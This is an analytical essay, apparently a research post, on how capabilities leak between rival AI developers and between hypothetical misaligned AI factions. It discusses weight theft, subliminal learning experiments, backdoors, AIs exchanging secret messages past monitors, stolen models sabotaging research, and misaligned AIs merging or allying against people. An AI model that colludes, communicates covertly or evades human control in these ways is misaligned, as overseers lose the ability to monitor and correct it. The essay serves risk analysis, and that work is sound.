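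But finding a weakness is often quicker than repairing it everywhere. A developer's computing power is spread across several suppliers whose security varies, and each new data centre adds places to attack. Anthropic expects attackers' abilities to improve faster than defences mature, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Having the best AI does not guarantee good monitoring, either. DW reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test, including an unreleased one more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Transformer, OpenAI missed many warning signs because it had not set up proper monitoring of its agents.

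For now, better AI probably helps thieves more than defenders. This could change once AI can rebuild a company's systems and not just find the security holes in them, especially if the leader's AI is far better than the thief's. θ would then fall as the gap widened, and a follower that had not stolen the weights while the race was close might never get another chance.

### Building the next model with the leader's last one

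A rival may be able to rent the leader's AI instead of stealing it. This is why Whitfill doubted, as mentioned earlier, that AI that builds better AI would secure anyone's lead. For example, a follower with access to OpenAI's GPT-8 could use it to build GPT-9 without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill concluded that the follower would be ahead and would have spent far less.

The claim that the follower saves money is easier to defend than the claim that it ends up ahead. OpenAI would have GPT-8 before any customer did, so it could start on GPT-9 first. The follower would overtake OpenAI only if it then worked faster, perhaps by buying more chips with the money it had saved. It would also have to rediscover any secret training methods that it could not learn from GPT-8.

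Renting the leader's model would help the follower even if it never overtook the leader, because renting weakens the leader's feedback. In the simple gap law, the leader pulls away at the rate rG because its research uses better AI. That term disappears if the follower can rent the same AI, even though the follower's own models are still worse. With d = 1, r = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, the gap normally grows without limit, but it settles at d/δ = 5 if the follower can rent the leader's best model freely.

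Partial access can also be enough. Let w be how far the best model for rent stands between the follower's own model, at 0, and the leader's best, at 1. The gap then settles at

d/(δ − (1 − w)r)

as long as the bottom line is positive. With the same values, w has to be above one-third. Halfway, the gap settles at 20, and at three-quarters it settles at 8. These figures assume that the follower can rent as much AI labour as it would otherwise run itself, and they ignore the rent, which the leader could spend on more chips.

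### Keeping the best model at home

Whitfill asked whether a leader could use legal or technical means to stop its AI from helping competitors. One reply was that the leader would use its best model internally and sell general models that are much less capable, narrow models that are very good at one kind of task, or finished products made by AI. For example, a company could sell a new drug without selling the AI that designed it.

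Anthropic's recent decisions show that a leader can practically withhold a model or restrict its use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company disclosed a stronger model, called Model 2 in its risk report, that it had no plans to release at the time. Anthropic also sells the same model weights in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 is available only to invited organisations, while the public version, Claude Fable 5, does not answer questions about several subjects, including distillation, as *Behold Mythos!* reports. Many of these restrictions were meant to prevent misuse in hacking or biology, but a leader could use similar ones to hold back competitors.

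Another reply suggested limiting how much AI labour outsiders can buy. If automated research takes enormous computing power, a quota could give ordinary customers plenty and still be far too small for a rival's research programme. But the rival could get around the quota by spreading its purchases over many accounts, as Anthropic says some Chinese developers have done. A ban on research use would be even harder to enforce, because much of the programming for building AI looks like other programming.

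Technical limits can also fail. Developers hide most of a model's reasoning, partly because rivals could learn from it. In August 2026, researchers described a flaw that exposed the full reasoning of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Transformer, someone had reported the flaw in May, but the companies had not fixed it.

A renter's gain also depends on how good the AI is at research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said in August that Claude made the company's own research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. A follower that already had a decent model would have gained less than that by switching to Claude. If AI later makes research ten times faster, access to the leader's model will be worth far more to the follower, and the leader will have a much stronger reason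 to refuse to rent it out.

Someone who replied to Whitfill thought it likely that a rival would steal the weights, which would get around every limit on access. But a thief and a customer receive different things:

| | Stolen weights | Rented model |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The best one the thief can reach, including unreleased models, with no updates | The best one the leader is willing to sell, with updates |
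| Computing power | The thief must supply it | The leader supplies it |
| Control over use | The thief's | The leader's, through terms, filters and quotas |
| Further training | Unrestricted | Only what the leader permits |
| The leader's training methods | Mostly missing | Mostly missing |

A follower short of chips might prefer to rent, as long as the leader sells a good enough model. A state with plenty of chips has more to gain from theft.

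Each restriction on legitimate access makes theft comparatively more attractive, as Anthropic's August report notes. Keeping the best model internal adds to this by widening the gap between what a rival can buy and what it could steal. A leader that stops renting out its best model before it can protect the weights may therefore reduce leakage through rental but increase leakage through theft.

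## What would set leakage rates among misaligned AI systems?

Nobody has measured how fast knowledge would leak between competing factions of misaligned AIs, because no such factions have been observed. Any estimate has to rely on assumptions about how they would probably work and on experiments with today's models, in which no model had to keep knowledge from a rival faction.

### Can copies keep a secret?

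As Bostrom and Kokotajlo pointed out, a leader made up of AIs has no staff for a rival to recruit. If the AIs are copies of one model and share goals, none of them has a reason to sell secrets either. This would lower δ, perhaps by a lot.

But copies with identical weights may still have different goals. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to favor wolves. When given the same general instructions as in training, the model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers to questions about animals. Without instructions, it did so in 13%, compared with 9% before training. The copies in a faction would work on different tasks under different instructions, so some might act on different preferences. This is weak evidence that a faction would split, because a preference for wolves is much simpler than a long-term goal.

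Copies also share weaknesses. A deception that gets one copy to reveal a secret will probably work on the others, just as a prompt that gets round a chatbot's safeguards for one user usually works for the next. This matters most if a rival has the same weights, because it can then practise in private. If only one trick in 1,000 works, a rival that tries 3,000 unrelated tricks on its own copy has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. The target sees nothing until the rival uses it. A rival without the weights would have to practise on the target, which could notice the early failures and warn its other copies. Shared weaknesses therefore raise δ mainly between factions that hold each other's models.

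A faction also needs computers. Unless it owns them, the people who run them can watch its traffic, copy its files or switch it off. Watching its traffic might reveal less than they hope, because AIs can already send each other secret messages even when their developers trained them separately, according to *If Anyone Builds It*'s online supplement, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* But the operators can copy files without understanding them. Renting computers therefore probably raises leakage to the people who run them, and to a rival faction only if it can influence those people or break into the same data centre.

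Together, these factors suggest that leaks from a faction of copies would be rare but large. Less would leak through loose conversations and job changes, but a rival that gained access could take everything the copies had learned in training. As the earlier illustration of random thefts showed, a leader can get very far ahead between rare leaks even if the average leakage rate seems high enough to limit its lead.

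### Whose side is a stolen model on?

Stolen weights are worth less to a thief if the model has goals of its own. A faction that runs a rival's model unchanged may be running an agent that is loyal to the rival. Such an agent could sabotage the thief's research or leak the thief's secrets to the rival.

The thief could keep the model isolated and check all its work. Suppose the stolen model does research ten times faster than the thief's own AI, and checking a piece of work takes a fifth as long as the thief's AI would take to do it. Each task then takes 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 of the original time, so the thief works about 3.3 times faster instead of ten. If the stolen model were 100 times faster, the thief would still work only 4.8 times faster. In this example, checking limits the gain to less than fivefold, however fast the stolen model is.

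In practice the limit could be tighter, because the thief has to check the work of a model more capable than itself. The book's supplement raises the same problem for people who want to use AIs to monitor other AIs, since the monitors may not be smart enough to recognise every trick. As the gap widened, the thief would have a greater need for a high δ, but δ would fall because the thief would find it harder to tell good work from sabotage.

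Retraining the model to serve the thief would remove the need for checking, but the thief would have to know how to give another AI the goals it chooses. The developers who produced these factions tried to do this and failed. An AI might be better at it, especially with full access to the weights, but it would also have to be sure it had succeeded.

The thief's safest choice is to study the stolen model without letting it do any work, for example by examining how it solves problems or by distilling it. That is slower than running the weights, so all these precautions lower δ compared with a theft by people who treat the model as a tool. This conclusion rests on an argument rather than an experiment. It also assumes that the thief is careful, but a faction about to lose the race might risk running the model.

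### Traits that travel with the answers

Training on a rival's answers may not be safe either. The model that liked wolves had picked up that preference from lists of numbers. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025.

In the basic experiment, researchers instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal. They then ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers and discard any answer containing more than numbers and punctuation. They train a second copy, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction, but when the researchers ask for its favourite animal, it often names the teacher's. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student whose teacher loved owls may also mention owls when answering everyday questions.

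Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher model's preference passed to the student only when both had started from the same weights. Their mathematical explanation is that when a student shares its teacher's starting weights, learning to imitate the teacher on any task also moves it closer to the teacher in other respects.

Later experiments give mixed evidence about this result. Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They found it was strongest with LoRA and vanished when they trained all of the model's weights. LoRA uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect also mostly disappeared when the student's instructions changed between training and testing.

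Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect while training all the weights of a small model. They also found it between models with nothing obvious in common. They trained thousands of students from two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, and compared them with control students that had learned from unbiased teachers:

| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median rise in the chance of naming the animal, among those students |
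|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 10 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can occur without a shared base model, but it is much weaker. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models came only after the students had trained for so long that they got worse at ordinary language.

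The advantage of a shared base model disappeared with a second method, in which the student writes ordinary text and the teacher supplies the probability it would give to every possible next word. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students often acquired them as strongly from unrelated teachers as from teachers that shared their base model. A customer who rents a model usually can't see all these probabilities, but a thief with the weights can. The thief is therefore better placed to copy skills, but also more exposed to the rival's preferences.

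Part of the effect arose because the teacher gave the names of its favourite animal slightly more probability than usual, even in text that had nothing to do with animals. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the training signal, the student picked up much less of the preference. A faction that knew what its rival wanted could try something similar, but it would not know what to leave out if the rival had kept its goals secret. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that hidden preferences can also pass between different model families, and that audits of the trained models caught them only some of the time.

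The experiments mostly concern preferences for animals in small models, and nobody has shown that a complicated plan to help one AI against another could be transmitted the same way. If it could, the effect on leakage would depend on whether the follower noticed. A follower that noticed would be wary and learn less from its rival, which would lower δ. One that didn't would come to share the leader's goals as it closed the capability gap, so δ would look high even though the two were no longer rivals.

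### Can different designs use each other's improvements?

Leaked knowledge helps a rival only if the rival's system can use it. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky thought this would be hard even for two AIs with the same design. If both saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of it and build further ideas on that concept. They would then need a special language to exchange those ideas directly. But Yudkowsky doubted that the need for translation would stop superintelligences from sharing knowledge in the long run.

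Both sides of that debate were partly right. Hanson expected designs to converge, and most leading language models now use the transformer. But he also expected AI projects to build on shared libraries of knowledge, and he called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture would be enough for human-level intelligence. Developers have mostly trained each new model from raw text, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. They can often combine two versions of the same base model by averaging their weights, but this generally fails for models that started from different weights.

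For improvements made by AI, the evidence so far favours Hanson. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a coding agent repeatedly rewrote its own program and raised its score on a set of programming tasks from 14% to 31%. The improved program also outperformed the original when researchers swapped in a different language model. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports the same for GPT and Claude models. All the changes that improved performance in that study mainly concerned how the agent organised its work and used its tools, and few depended on the habits of a particular model. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) found that improvements from a newer method carried over to other models more reliably than those from an older one.

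These systems changed only the program around the language model, not its weights, so their improvements were about as easy to share as any could be. The models also read the same human languages and used the same kinds of tools. Two factions that had developed private codes and redesigned their own networks might have much less in common. The experiments are therefore good evidence for some leakage between different designs today, but weak evidence for it late in an intelligence explosion.

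Even a small share of improvements that fit only the leader could matter. Suppose that, before any leakage, the leader gains 1 unit a year on the follower. Four-fifths of that gain is in a form the follower can use, and half of the usable part of the gap leaks away each year. There is no feedback. The usable part of the gap settles at 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, but the rest grows by 0.2 a year for as long as the race lasts:

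| | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable part of the gap | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Unusable part of the gap | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Leakage as a share of the whole gap, δ | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The gap in this race passes 2.5 in the sixth year and keeps growing, although an observer who measured δ early on would conclude that it would settle at that level. The follower could avoid this by switching to the leader's design, but it would have to give up anything that worked only with its old design, and might have to rebuild itself in a form whose goals it could not predict.

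### Trading knowledge, or merging

Factions might also share knowledge on purpose. Two followers could pool their discoveries to keep the leader from dominating either of them. In the gap law this lowers d, because the followers are learning from each other rather than from the leader. A leader worried about such an alliance might offer some of its own knowledge to keep the peace, as in the pacts between states described earlier, and that would raise δ.

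Such trades are risky because the buyer has to use something a rival made. Training data could carry hidden preferences, and a large program could contain a back door. Some knowledge is easier to check. A faction can verify a mathematical proof step by step, and it can test whether a short new algorithm is faster than its old one. Such knowledge would probably pass between distrustful factions more readily than data or weights would. This is a guess about incentives, but the same incentives would apply to people.

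A merger would go much further, because it would put all the knowledge of both AIs in one place and close the gap between them. In *trade or merge?*, a mailing list post, Dai (2008) compared two AIs to two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and put up with not knowing what the other side knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but managers of the merged company may pursue their own interests. Two AIs might avoid that as well by building a third AI to serve both their goals, for example by giving 60% of its weight to one side's goals and 40% to the other's.

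*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that an AI that lets people switch it off or change it would have trouble merging with one that does not, because the merged AI could not both allow this and refuse it. AI systems under human control could therefore be left out of the merger, facing rivals that shared everything with each other and nothing with anyone else. Mergers would also undermine Hanson's hope that the institutions AIs need among themselves would protect people, because AIs that could merge would need laws much less.

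But mergers may be harder than this suggests. *why should we expect ais to coordinate well* argues that AIs may not have goals written down that another AI could add to its own. Today's models certainly don't. The same piece compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. A faction could also agree to a merger but hide a copy of its old self, which a person can't do.

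Building trust also conflicts with secrecy. To prove what it wants, a faction might have to show its rival its weights, which contain most of what it knows. The rival could then take the knowledge and refuse the deal. If the factions could prove their goals without revealing anything else, a merger would become much more likely. Until then, the need for inspection would either prevent a deal or cause a very large leak before the deal was complete.

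A leader that is pulling away has reason to delay a deal because it can expect better terms later, while a follower has reason to hurry. Deals are therefore most likely between factions when the gap is small and both expect it to stay small. Extra leakage also changes the gap least in these cases.

### Should people help the weaker faction?

People might try to keep misaligned factions evenly matched by passing the leader's discoveries to the follower. With the opening section's values, closing another 30% of the gap each year would raise δ from 0.2 to 0.5, enough to make the lead level off instead of growing without limit.

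They would need a way to get the knowledge. People who ran the leader's computers could copy its files without understanding them, but not once the leader had its own machines. They would also have to keep up as research accelerated, which probably means handing the job to an AI they trust. And they would need to know which faction was ahead, although both would have reason to hide their best models.

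Leakage rates would also depend on what the misaligned systems passed on. The leader's weights would give the follower an agent that might still be loyal to the leader. A short description of a better algorithm would be safer for the follower, but harder for people to extract.

Even a successful effort would have a serious drawback. Suppose the leading faction stands at 10 on a logarithmic scale, the weaker faction at 7, and the best AI that people trust at 6. If people help the weaker faction reach 9, the gap between the factions falls from 3 to 1, but people then face two hostile factions far ahead of their own AI instead of one. If they can pass knowledge to anyone, the AI they trust seems a better recipient, as long as they are right to trust it.

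The factions might also stop competing once they noticed what people were doing. The book's supplement compares the plan to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The children may benefit while the sociopaths fight each other, and may reward informers from a chest of treasure, but only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* uses a closer analogy, in which a tribe tries to play two colonial powers against each other by leaking information between them. The two powers hate each other far more than they hate the tribe, but their representatives meet often and understand each other easily, while each sees the tribe only occasionally. They work out what the tribe is doing, and the side it favoured gets a better offer from its enemy than the tribe could make. On this view, AI factions could ally against people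 without being loyal to each other, as long as they communicate faster and better with each other than with people.

One reader objected that misaligned AIs have no more reason to ally with one another than with people. If some AIs are at least partly aligned with human interests, they might form a coalition centred on people and push the other AIs into a second one. The reader gave the example of the alliance of democracies against the Axis powers in the Second World War.

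Much depends on what each side can offer and enforce. Two AI factions with completely different goals would both lose if people shut them down, so they can gain by cooperating even if they plan to fight later. People can offer computing power and permission to keep running, which are valuable to an AI that cannot yet get them by force, so an alliance with people is most plausible early on. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes striking deals with misaligned AIs during that period, which could help people prevent takeover attempts by more dangerous AIs built later. If an AI gave people information about how a later model worked or what it was hiding as part of such a deal, leakage to people would increase without making a second AI faction stronger.

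People could also try to lower leakage between factions by keeping models on separate networks, protecting each model's weights from the others and not training one model on another's answers. This would make it harder for the factions to plan together, because the channels that carry discoveries can also carry proposals. But it would also remove one of the things that helps rivals keep up with the leading faction. There is no evidence yet that could settle whether people would lose more from one faction dominating or from several cooperating.

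### Relatives and strangers

The factors can add up very differently. At one extreme, two rivals hold copies of the same model, perhaps because one stole it from the other, and a misaligned faction grows out of each copy. At the other, the factions come from unrelated systems with strong security:

| | Copies of one model family | Unrelated, well-protected systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at the start | Close to zero | Could be large |
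| Using the other side's improvements | Easy at first, harder as the models change | Easy for general methods, hard for changes to the weights |
| Tricking the other side's copies | Each side can practise in private | Each side has to practise on the real target |
| Learning from the other side's answers | Likely to pass on preferences as well | Less likely to, unless the learner has the other's probabilities |
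| Agreeing on a deal | Easier | Harder |
| Leakage rate | Probably high | Probably low |

Suppose again that d = 1 and r = 0.3, and that the leakage rates are 1 a year for the related factions and 0.1 for the unrelated ones (both rates are invented). The gap between the related factions settles at about 1.4, while the gap between the unrelated ones reaches 32 after ten years and keeps growing faster. The related factions would probably also have a smaller d, since they start with the same abilities, unless one of them had many more chips.

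Related factions might soon diverge. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, Pythia models that shared their starting weights but saw their training data in a different order passed on preferences much more weakly than identical models did. If methods and skills transfer in the same way, each round of separate training would make each faction's improvements a little less useful to the other.

The related factions might also not be rivals. If both copies kept the original model's goals, they would belong to the same faction, even with different owners. Each could pass its owner's secrets to the other, and both owners would lose their leads while the AIs gained. The copies would compete only if something gave them different goals, such as further training by their owners.

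People who hope to benefit from a balance between factions therefore face a tradeoff. The similarities that would keep related factions level would also make it easier for them to understand each other and agree on a deal. Unrelated factions would have more trouble cooperating, but one of them would be more likely to pull away from the others. People could try to keep unrelated factions level by passing on only discoveries that the recipient can check, but this would work only while people still controlled the machines and could understand what the leading faction had found.
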